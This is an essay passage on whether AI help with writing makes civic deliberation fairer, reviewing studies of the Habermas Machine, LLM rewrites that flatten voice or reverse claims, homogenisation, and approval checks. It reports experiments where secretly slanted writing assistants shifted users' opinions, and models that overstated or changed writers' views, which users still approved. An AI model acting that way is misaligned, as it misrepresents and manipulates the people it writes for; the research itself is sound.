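Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish "competitive" uses of AI, which replace a person's skill, from "complementary" uses, which strengthen it. Drafting a polished argument from Joe's rough notes for him to present as his own would be competitive, while coaching him by asking what experience or value he is drawing on would be complementary. Chwalisz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which people who had used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they lost access to it. If the same is true of discussion, Joe might arrive on Saturday with an excellent paragraph and be unable to answer Anna's questions about it.

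That is a good reason to prefer coaching before a meeting, but it doesn't justify refusing Joe a draft when he is filling in a form. The form is meant to tell the county what residents want, not to teach them civic skills. Anna can already write the sentence the county needs, so making Joe practise first would preserve her advantage while he practises.

It is also unclear whether coaching would narrow the gap. A coach can help Anna only so much with a form, but could help her much more in a debate by preparing her to answer every objection. If Joe used the same time to work out his main point, both would improve and Anna might still win most of the arguments. Organisers could test this by coaching a random half of the participants and comparing the effect on people who had previously found it easy to state their views with the effect on those who had found it hard.

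### What the Habermas Machine does

The Habermas Machine is the most thoroughly tested system of this general kind, although it mediates between people and does not coach them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants usually worked in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and never spoke to each other. A round took about 15 minutes:

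1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. The system combines the predictions as if they were votes in a ranked-choice election, and uses the result to choose what to show the group.
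4. The participants rank the statements they see, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

This procedure would suit Joe better than the county's form in one respect. He has to write twice, but he also ranks statements, which requires him only to recognise what he agrees with. If the system misreads his opinion, he can vote against the resulting statement. As with a ballot, though, he can support the right of appeal only if it is among the options.

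Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first winning statement about two thirds of the time.

Tessler and colleagues (2024) also checked whether the statements neglected minorities. They used software to place every opinion and every group statement on a line running from disagreement to agreement with the proposal. They then estimated the weight *w* in

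position of statement = *w* × position of minority + (1 − *w*) × position of majority

On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its share, and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques evidently had some effect. But people's own opinions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

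These are good results for people with unpopular opinions, but they do not measure equality between fluent and less fluent writers. Suppose Anna and Joe are the two people in a group of five who oppose the housing software. A statement that borrowed heavily from Anna and ignored Joe could still give their side its full weight. The line also shows only how far a text is for or against something. If the statement opposed the software because of its cost and left out appeals, its position on the line might not change.

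Sharoff points out that the study did not take differences between subgroups into account. Researchers could check for these differences now, because Tessler and colleagues (2024) released their data and the participants themselves ranked the statements. They could have a model predict each person's ranking from their written opinion, then compare the prediction with the real ranking. If the predictions were much worse for people who wrote 15 words than for people who wrote 150, the system would be better at serving people who write more.

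### Who has used AI to complain

Some of the best evidence on who uses AI help comes from complaints about banks and other financial companies that Americans send to a government agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 of these complaints and estimated the share of text that a language model had written or substantially changed. That share rose from 1.5% before ChatGPT, a figure that reflects false alarms, to 17.7% in August 2024.

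New technology has usually spread first among better-educated people, but in the third quarter of 2024 the estimated share of AI-assisted writing was higher in areas with fewer college graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). The gap was wider within highly urban areas, at 21.4% and 17.8%. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may be an equalising tool for consumers. But the share varied more by place than by education, at 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere.

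The figures describe areas, so they cannot show which residents used AI. Graduates might have written most of the AI-assisted complaints in a less-educated area. The data also leave out people who gave up before filing a complaint. If AI help led people to file complaints they would not otherwise have written, that would be a gain in *s*, and a more important one than better prose from people who would have complained anyway.

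Liang and colleagues say further research is needed to establish whether AI gets consumers better results. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites experimental and observational work by Sang and Bae, who found that complaints written with ChatGPT use measurably different language from other complaints. Even if such complaints succeeded more often, it would still be unclear who benefits. People who think of using ChatGPT may be more persistent or keep better records. Even in an experiment that assigned the help at random, the average gain could combine a large benefit for graduates with a small one for everybody else.

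In Priest's experiment, changing the style of a complaint while keeping the facts the same barely affected how often AI systems awarded money. This suggests that if AI help wins people more money, it probably does so mainly by adding facts to their complaints. Priest's materials include instructions for rating how clearly a complaint alleges a specific error by the bank and how severe a loss it describes. A customer who writes only "they took my money and won't talk to me" scores badly on both, and a chatbot could fix that by asking how much the bank took, when, and what it had promised. Human staff may care more about style than Priest's AI systems did, in which case better writing would help too.

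### When help widens the gap

We assumed in the calculation at the start of this section that everyone uses the help and that it works equally well for all of them. The table shows the results for the same hypothetical groups when we relax each assumption in turn.

| | More articulate group | Less articulate group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Help halves every loss | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
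| Only half of the less articulate group uses it | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Everyone uses it, but the model often misreads the less articulate group (*r* = 0.6) | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

When the model often misreads the less articulate group, its members still end up slightly better off than without help, but further behind the other group. Joe could truthfully say that the chatbot had helped him even if the county's summary was less equal than before.

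Tessler and colleagues (2026) concede this risk, and there is some evidence of unequal accuracy. Sharoff reports on a project that used six language models to predict people's policy choices. All six did better than assuming that people agree with their party, but they were more accurate for people who were college-educated, younger or liberal. This gap may not be due to misreading, since Scott Althaus found that less informed people answer survey questions more randomly. That would make their choices harder to predict however well a model understood them.

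Dialect is another possible source of error. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and the models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The same year, Eve Fleisig and colleagues found that ChatGPT understood several non-standard varieties of English less well and replied to them more condescendingly. Fleisig's result is the more direct evidence on whether models understand what a speaker wants, since Hofmann's concerns what they assume about the speaker. Both teams tested models that are now well out of date. Priest's finding from late 2026 that style had only small effects is more reassuring about current systems, but it comes from complaints with the facts intact, and a dialect speaker's short, ambiguous comment is harder to interpret.

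*Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups* found that GPT-3 also treated less-educated users differently when discussing climate change. It offered them more justification, such as links and scientific research, but used more negative words, and these users had a worse experience. GPT-3 is several generations old, but the result shows why an average satisfaction score is not enough to judge an AI interviewer.

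Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that when the system is unsure of a person's preferences, it could work with a range of possibilities instead of a single best guess, or ask that person a clarifying question. It could also show people its predictions so that they can correct them. But a system that asks only when it is unsure would not catch its confident mistakes. The county employee who filed Joe's comment under "poor communication" probably had no doubts, and a model might be equally confident.

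Correcting a prediction or a draft takes some skill too. If a chatbot wrongly predicts that Anna wants clearer letters, she can reply, "No, I want an official to be able to overturn the decision." Joe may see that a prediction is wrong but manage to say only "not really". Fluent users can also explain what they need from the start. A chatbot can reduce this advantage by offering alternatives, such as "Is it more that the letter was confusing, or that nobody could change the decision?" Joe can answer that easily, although the question limits him to the possibilities it lists.

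People who don't use AI may also be worse off when others do. Sharoff warns that developers often train summarising models on formal texts such as news articles and government reports, so these models may overlook informal comments. If most of the county's residents sent in polished paragraphs, an unaided comment like Joe's might look even less like a serious contribution. In that case, AI help for some people would lower *r* for the rest.

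### The missing conversation

Critics of the Habermas Machine object that it leaves out exchange between citizens. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, one of Summerfield's co-authors, compares its users to people isolated in pods. He argues that deliberation is a social process that depends on trust and empathy, and that people learn what others value partly through friction. The study measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect or understand each other. He also worries that people may examine a statement less critically because they think a machine is neutral. Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that the procedure counts as deliberation.

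Tessler and colleagues (2024) had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any mediation, and these groups came no closer to agreement. With the Habermas Machine, agreement rose by about eight percentage points. But reading four strangers' paragraphs is a very limited form of discussion, so the experiment does not show how the system compares with a well-run meeting. The researchers acknowledge that their method loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships.

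The critics are right about what is missing, but some of what is missing makes meetings unequal. Nobody can interrupt Joe while he types, and he doesn't have to compete with Anna for time. But conversation can repair misunderstandings that no one anticipated. Anna could repair one by asking Joe about the letter. She might also listen to him more carefully next time, which she would have no reason to do if she only ever read a machine's summary of his views.

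AI agents are a poor substitute for discussion among people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviewed 1,980 simulated discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' arguments were about as respectful and well justified as people's, but their perspectives were about a third as diverse.

Organisers can combine private help with a real meeting, as the Japanese assemblies do. If the county did the same, Joe's concern would already be on the table's screen when the discussion began on Saturday, and Anna could still ask him about the letter. She would probably still argue better than Joe, but his concern would no longer go unmentioned just because he couldn't find the right moment or words to raise it.

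## The case that AI help replaces the participant's voice

Suppose Joe lets the county's chatbot write up his complaint. He types, "not right. my sister got a letter, rang up and they just read it back to her. wouldn't trust that thing with a dog." The chatbot offers, "Automated housing decisions should be transparent, and applicants should have access to clear information and support." A county employee could file this easily, but it leaves out Joe's hint that somebody should be able to change the decision. Other residents with different complaints may have received much the same sentence.

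Joe has lost his style, including his mention of the dog. He has also lost content, because his sister had information and needed someone with the power to act on her case. If the chatbot nudges everyone towards similar sentences, the county can't see how people differ. If Joe comes to believe the draft, his own later opinion also changes.

Losing Joe's style matters least in a record of values, because the county can give him a right of appeal without knowing how he talks. Losing content makes his record wrong, and losing the differences between residents makes the county look more united than it is, even if each resident finds the draft tolerable. The hardest loss to detect is a change in Joe's opinion caused by the AI's help, because he agrees with his record by the time anyone compares them. Such a change isn't always a loss. If Charles Taylor is right, putting a value into words can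 change it whoever helps, so the worry is about changes that come from the model's leanings rather than Joe's own thinking.

### Essays that stopped taking sides

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly, generating less than 40% of their text with it, and 12 of those 28 refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

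Another language model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. For example, if 30% of people writing alone had stayed neutral, about 51% of heavy users would have. Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users gave ratings similar to those of people without a model, and their essays were about as varied in meaning.

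Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it, so the 27 heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. People who have no strong opinion about money may be happier to hand the essay over, and the light users may have had more to say. The heavy users' essays may therefore say "it depends" because the model replaced their opinions, or because they had no strong opinion to begin with.

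Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, because chance should give both groups a similar mix. If the model had no effect on neutrality, the two groups would have similar shares of neutral essays. The light users would then have to be less neutral than people without access to balance out the heavy users. But 100 people is still a small sample for measuring an effect that occurs in about half of one group.

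### When a grammar check changes the claim

A separate test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the comments to three language models, using five instructions that ranged from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

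The students had made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked for a grammar edit reversed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could reap the cars' advantages. A clerk in a public consultation could easily have counted this opponent as a supporter who wanted better preparation.

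The experts' comments partly concerned claims and evidence, so they may have led the models to change more than grammar. But the comments can't be the main cause of the shift, because it was larger without them. Abdulhai and colleagues say the models often changed a student's conclusion, but they support this with examples, so the test is better evidence that a light edit can reverse a claim than of how often it does. The models were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku. Better models exist now, though a county on a tight budget might well choose a small, cheap one.

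### The parts of a story that carry a reason

Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. The models' arguments also relied more on logic and statistics, and less on personal experience, than people's did. The edits therefore removed much of what Iris Marion Young hoped storytelling would bring into public discussion.

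*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 personal narratives, including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken memories. When the models were asked to improve a story while keeping its meaning, their versions had longer words, 31% fewer contractions and 9% fewer first-person pronouns than the originals. The drop in pronouns is much smaller than in the student essays, perhaps because it is hard to tell a story about oneself without "I".

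Contractions fell most in the transcripts of speech, less in the Reddit posts and least in the written recollections, so the models changed this feature most for people whose text was most like speech. If the same holds for consultations, Joe's comment would change more than Anna's, which already reads like a council document.

Van Nuenen concludes that the rewrites mainly changed form, because software that compares meanings gave the rewrites and originals similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90, against 0.22 for random pairs of texts. But such scores mostly reflect topic. The student's sentence about perks and cons would probably score as very similar to its near opposite, since both are about whether the advantages of self-driving cars outweigh the disadvantages.

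The rewritten stories also used words such as "because" and "therefore" less often, and abstract nouns such as "realization" more often. This change is harder to dismiss as style. If Joe says he distrusts the software *because* nobody on the phone could change the decision, the county can learn what he wants from his reason. Without it, the county learns only that he dislikes the software and that his sister has a housing problem. The "Religious Adherence" card left out the interviewed woman's reasons in a similar way.

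### What happens to differences between people

A model can also make people harder to tell apart without badly misrepresenting any of them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

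The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards Americans' unaided writing more than they moved Americans' writing towards Indians'. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to identify a writer's country. On the emails, which mention no food or festivals, it was right for 83% of those written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. Better grammar does not explain this, because the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

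The increase in similarity is modest, but the texts show why it could matter. One Indian participant, writing alone about Diwali, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, writing with AI suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but otherwise wrote about family gatherings, new clothes and "happiness and warmth", details that would suit Christmas nearly as well. The second writer may never have cared about the worship, but if they did, a reader looking for religious values would miss it.

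Many people now use AI to answer surveys without anyone offering it. For *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people who take part in online research, and 34% said they had used language models to answer open questions. The most common reason, according to Zulkey (2024) in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, was needing help to express their thoughts, which is the difficulty AI-assisted articulation is supposed to address.

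Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared answers that people had written before ChatGPT with answers that language models generated. The models' answers were more alike and more positive. People's answers were more concrete and emotional, and sometimes described Black Americans, Democrats or Republicans in dehumanising terms. If AI help removed that language, the county would not know that the hostility existed. Xu gives the example of a workplace survey in which every answer is nice, so discrimination looks like a solved problem. However, the models wrote these answers without a participant, so the comparison doesn't show what results when people mix a model's text with their own.

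Real survey answers show a similar pattern. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked 250 people about drones and privacy, and used records of typing and pasting to identify answers that a language model had probably helped to write. These answers covered more themes but were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the other answers. Only 11.1% asked for collected data to be deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. An analyst who judged answers by how many themes they covered would have preferred the suspected AI answers and underestimated how many people wanted deletion.

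Some of this gap may have come from the participants themselves. More than 80% of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, appeared to use a model in one version of the survey, but under 10% did on the rival site Prolific. Most of the suspected answers therefore came from Mechanical Turk, whose workers may care less about deletion or about the survey. Xu and Malkin also could not distinguish people who had asked a model to tidy up an opinion from those who had asked it to supply one.

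### Opinions that follow the text

AI help with writing can also change what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

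People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely to argue in its favour as people who wrote alone. In a later survey, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they had not simply let it write for them. Few noticed the slant, and even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

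GPT-3 is long obsolete, but newer experiments have found the same effect. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues describe two experiments with 2,582 people in which a biased assistant shifted participants' attitudes towards its position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reported the study's publication in March 2026. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-written arguments did, and that warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift.

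A likely explanation is that people write part of the opinion themselves and then take it for their own. Something similar may have happened to the students who chose posters after writing down their reasons.

The researchers in these experiments deliberately set the assistants to favour one side, which a county would presumably not do. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, so the change may have faded later. The experiments are good evidence that a slanted assistant can influence its users, but they don't show that an ordinary one does so to the same degree. To find out, a researcher would need to know what people thought before they saw any suggestions.

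### How far each person moves

A simple model helps explain who loses most from a draft. Suppose opinions about the housing software run from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). The language model has a default, meaning the position its text leans towards when the participant gives it little direction. The draft mixes the two:

recorded view = (1 − *w*) × own view + *w* × default

Here *w* is the weight of the default, from 0 (the record is entirely the participant's view) to 1 (it is entirely the model's). *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) applies the same kind of weighted average to writing style. It proves that one shared model can erase differences between writers if the pressure to conform is strong enough, while models adapted to each writer can preserve some of those differences.

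If a supporter is at +2 and an opponent at −2, with a default of +1 and *w* = 0.4, the supporter's record is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = +1.6 and the opponent's is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.8. The gap shrinks from 4 to 2.4. The opponent moves by 1.2 and the supporter by 0.4, because the opponent started three times as far from the default. Their average also rises from 0 to +0.4, so an evenly divided county would appear to lean towards the software's default.

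If *w* were the same for everyone, residents would at least stay in the right order, and an analyst who knew *w* and the default could recover their original views. Neither is true if less fluent people accept more of the draft.

| Resident | Own view | *w* | Recorded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | +2 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Opponent | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Fluent opponent | −2 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| Less fluent opponent | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
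| Fluent, milder opponent | −1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The fluent and less fluent opponents hold the same view equally strongly, but the fluent one corrects the draft and gets a much more accurate record. The help that was meant to remove articulacy bias has therefore produced it. The less fluent opponent even looks milder than a fluent neighbour who objects only half as much. If *w* rose above two thirds, an opponent at −2 would be recorded as a supporter.

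A less fluent resident whose own view is +1 loses nothing at any value of *w*, because the default matches that view. The people harmed are those who are less fluent and whose views are far from the default. Even they may be better off with the draft than without help. The county filed Joe's unaided comment under the wrong heading, so a diluted objection could still be an improvement.

Some evidence suggests that *w* differs between people. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions supplied 53% of the text in essays by Indian participants and 42% in essays by Americans, possibly because suggestions appeal more to people writing in a second language. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Irene Picton and colleagues, in which young people who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, while those who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking.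 However, the share of borrowed words is only a rough guide to *w*, because someone can accept a whole draft that says exactly what they think, or accept a single phrase that reverses their position.

People also resist drafts they disagree with. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant opposed their view. This lowers *w* for those furthest from the default, so the model's three-to-one ratio is too pessimistic for them. But to resist a draft, people have to notice the disagreement and have something to write instead, which is easier for Anna than for Joe.

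The default is harder to identify and varies by subject. The essays on money drifted towards neutrality, and those on self-driving cars towards approval. On moral questions, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Reddit users who had judged 1,618 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to pay for a brother's degree. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most frequent. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The difference in variety was largest for dilemmas that divided people.

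One model answering many times will vary less than dozens of strangers. This is a reason not to call the model a worse moral thinker than any single Reddit user, but the lack of variety would still be a problem for the county, which would also be using one model for thousands of residents. Russo and colleagues tested models that are now old, and asked for the models' own judgments instead of drafts of someone else's. Their results suggest what a model's default views might be, but don't show how much of those views reaches a participant's record.

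The default may also suit some countries better than others. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o mini was asked, in the languages of international values surveys, whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and tax evasion can be justified. Its answers were closest to those of people in Western countries, and made Western and other countries look more alike than they are. Asking in the local language was not enough to get the local view. The study tested only one older model, but its results are a reason for organisers abroad to test a default before relying on it.

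### People rephrase each other too

Defenders of AI help can point out that people also distort one another's views, as the county employee did with Joe's first comment and the discussion leaders did in São Tomé and Príncipe. Van Nuenen notes that transcription and editing have always shaped texts before scholars read them.

Earlier software did so too. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained programs to guess researchers' native languages from English summaries of their papers. The better program was right 73% of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63% for those from 2023 to 2025, but most of the fall came by 2016 to 2022. Utami and Sasano link it to improved machine translation. When they had recent language models rewrite the summaries, the traces of the native language faded further.

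This reply is strong because the experiments on essays and stories compare models with people writing or revising their own work. They don't show that Joe would fare better with a tired note-taker. But twenty note-takers have different defaults, and if some lean towards the software and others against it, their errors partly cancel in the county's total. A single model that leans the same way thousands of times produces an error that doesn't shrink as more residents take part. The advantage of human helpers is smaller if the county hires all twenty from the same graduate programme, since they may share a vocabulary and a view of what a sensible resident would want.

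Defenders also argue that the problem comes from asking a model to write, and that it could instead ask questions or quote the participant. The results for light users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment give this argument some support, though those participants chose to use the model lightly. HABERMOLT adds some support, since its agents wrote more varied opinions after topic interviews.

Van Nuenen tested a simpler remedy by telling the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone. This made the average change in style 32% smaller. The models largely stopped removing contractions and added fewer emotional words, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only about 10% to 15%, and words such as "because" still became rarer. The instruction seems to have reduced embellishment more than deletion. A county that adds "keep the resident's voice" to its prompt should still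 check whether the edited text includes the resident's reasons.

Quotation would make that check easier. If the chatbot filed "wants someone who can change a decision" next to Joe's own "they just read it back to her", a reader could see where the summary came from and disagree with it. The model would still choose which words to quote, and might leave out the ones that matter. The wording of its questions can also influence what Joe says. "What should have happened when she rang?" leaves him free to answer in his own way, whereas "Would clearer information have helped?" invites him to agree with the default.

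The county could compare these methods by randomly assigning residents to write alone, receive a full draft, answer questions only, or receive a summary built from their own phrases. It would first ask residents to place their views on a scale, then have readers who don't know which method was used place each finished text on the same scale. For anyone whose view differs from the default, *w* is the distance the text has moved from their original view towards the default, divided by the distance between the two. In the example, the opponent's text moved 1.2 out of a possible 3, so *w* is 0.4. Averaging within groups would reduce the effect of readers' errors, and comparing residents who usually write a lot with those who write little would show which method keeps *w* low for both.

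## Whether approving the text makes it one's own

The county can answer complaints about the chatbot's draft by pointing out that Joe approved it. The chatbot showed him its sentence about transparency, clear information and support, asked whether it represented what he cared about, and he clicked "yes". An approval check like this is the usual defence of AI-assisted articulation, and 89% of participants in the values card trial answered theirs favourably. The defence relies on a short argument:

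1. A person is the best judge of what that person values.
2. The person approves the text.
3. So the text states what the person values.

The first step is reasonable if it means that nobody else is better placed to judge, but the best available judge can still be wrong. On a questionnaire, a participant in *AI and My Values* rated the importance of living in a secure country 5 out of 6. A language model that had read his chats rated it 2 for him, because he had never mentioned the subject. When he read the model's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have disowned a value he held because the explanation was fluent. He was the judge both times, so we can't use the first step to decide which judgment to believe.

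A better reason to give Joe the last word is that the county will file the text under his name. He therefore has the authority to reject even an accurate draft, but his approval doesn't make a draft accurate.

The conclusion is also stronger than what Joe claimed by clicking. He wants clear information, so he can honestly approve a sentence in favour of it that leaves out the right of appeal. The second step helps the argument only if people compare the text with their own view before approving it.

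### Defending the opposite view

People often fail to notice when someone swaps their choice for another, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested for this in the moral opinions of 160 people in a Swedish park. Each person rated 12 statements on a nine-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. When the person turned the page, a slip of paper carrying the original statements came away, revealing reversed versions of two of them beside the same ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

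The participants read these statements aloud and explained their ratings after the experimenter repeated what each rating implied. They noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when participants had expressed a strong opinion by choosing an end of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

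The participants had some reason to trust the form because they had just filled it in themselves. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected only 12% of false answers in an experiment that used a similar magic trick, but 41% in a second experiment with a less magical procedure. The experiments differed in several ways, but one possible explanation is that people in the second found it easier to believe that something had gone wrong. If so, people may check a chatbot's draft more carefully than a form in their own handwriting.

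People may also keep a trace of their original opinion. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. Unlike earlier research in Sweden, the experiment did not change how people intended to vote. An approval check could therefore measure people's confidence as well as their agreement.

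In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the method on text written by AI. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and justified their choice, but four times each, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet. These people were comparing unfamiliar texts in which they had no stake. Joe cares about his sister's letter, so the results from Sweden are probably a better guide to how he would behave.

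### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People can also approve a text because it is true of nearly everyone. The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept such descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949), a psychologist gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, a typed sketch with each student's name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements, which included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", came from an astrology book. Thirty-four students rated the sketch 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well it revealed their personality.

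*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed many replications of this result, in which most people rated such a sketch good or excellent. The effect also occurs when people believe that software wrote the description. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, participants all received the same report, supposedly personalised by an algorithm, and rated its accuracy 6.7 out of 9 on average.

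Dickson and Kelly object to calling these people gullible. Most of the statements fit them, they have nothing to compare the sketch with, and people can often reject specific statements that are false. The mistake is to treat their approval as evidence that the test works. Similarly, Joe is right that he wants clear information, but the county would be wrong to conclude from this that the chatbot understood him.

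Forer's students judged single statements more critically than the whole sketch. On average they accepted about ten of the 13 statements, and only 12 of the 39 students agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. One student accepted just five statements and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but rated the test 4. Forer concluded that judging a description as a whole is more misleading than judging its parts, so a county should ask Joe about each claim in a draft separately.

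It should also ask whether the draft sets him apart from other people. In a 1984 study that Dickson and Kelly describe, participants who were asked about both accuracy and individuality rated general descriptions as *more* accurate than the results of a real personality test, but recognised them as less individual.

People accept descriptions of themselves more readily when the descriptions are flattering and when someone says they are "for you". A values card meets both conditions, because it follows a personal interview and describes what a person cares about at their best. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people compared their own written thoughts with an AI's more positive rewrites. On five-point scales, the rewrites scored 0.61 higher than their own writing for matching the self they aspired to, but 1.29 lower for matching their current self. Someone asked only "Does this represent what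 you care about?" could be answering about either self.

### The habit of agreeing

Some people agree with a statement largely because they are asked whether they agree. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60% agreed with the first statement and about 57% with the second. If the two groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

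In a later review, Jon Krosnick and Presser put the average effect nearer ten percentage points. They also reported that acquiescence is more common among people with less formal education. These respondents may agree partly out of politeness towards a better-educated interviewer and partly because finding fault with a statement takes effort.

The people who most need help with wording may also be the most likely to approve whatever they get, which is a serious problem for approval checks. Graduates and early school-leavers could therefore approve their drafts at the same rate even if the school-leavers' drafts were much worse. But if the school-leavers approve more often, they may also be genuinely pleased, since the draft improves more on what they could have written alone. The approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

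### What writers approve and readers see

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of approval with AI-drafted opinions. In it, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points, then as a paragraph. A language model received only one of these and wrote its own paragraph, which the participant could edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases said it reflected their opinion better.

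Most people preferred the AI's paragraph even when the model had seen only their rating. The rating showed how strongly a person agreed but not why, so the model had to supply the reasons itself. People will have shared some of those reasons. But two people who both rate a proposal 80 may have quite different reasons, and the model had no information about which reasons each person held.

About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made the writers seem better educated. Most writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme. In a further study by Röttger and colleagues, some participants first read a warning that AI tends to do this, but they edited and preferred the AI text about as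 often as before. A general warning evidently doesn't help people find the particular sentence that overstates their views.

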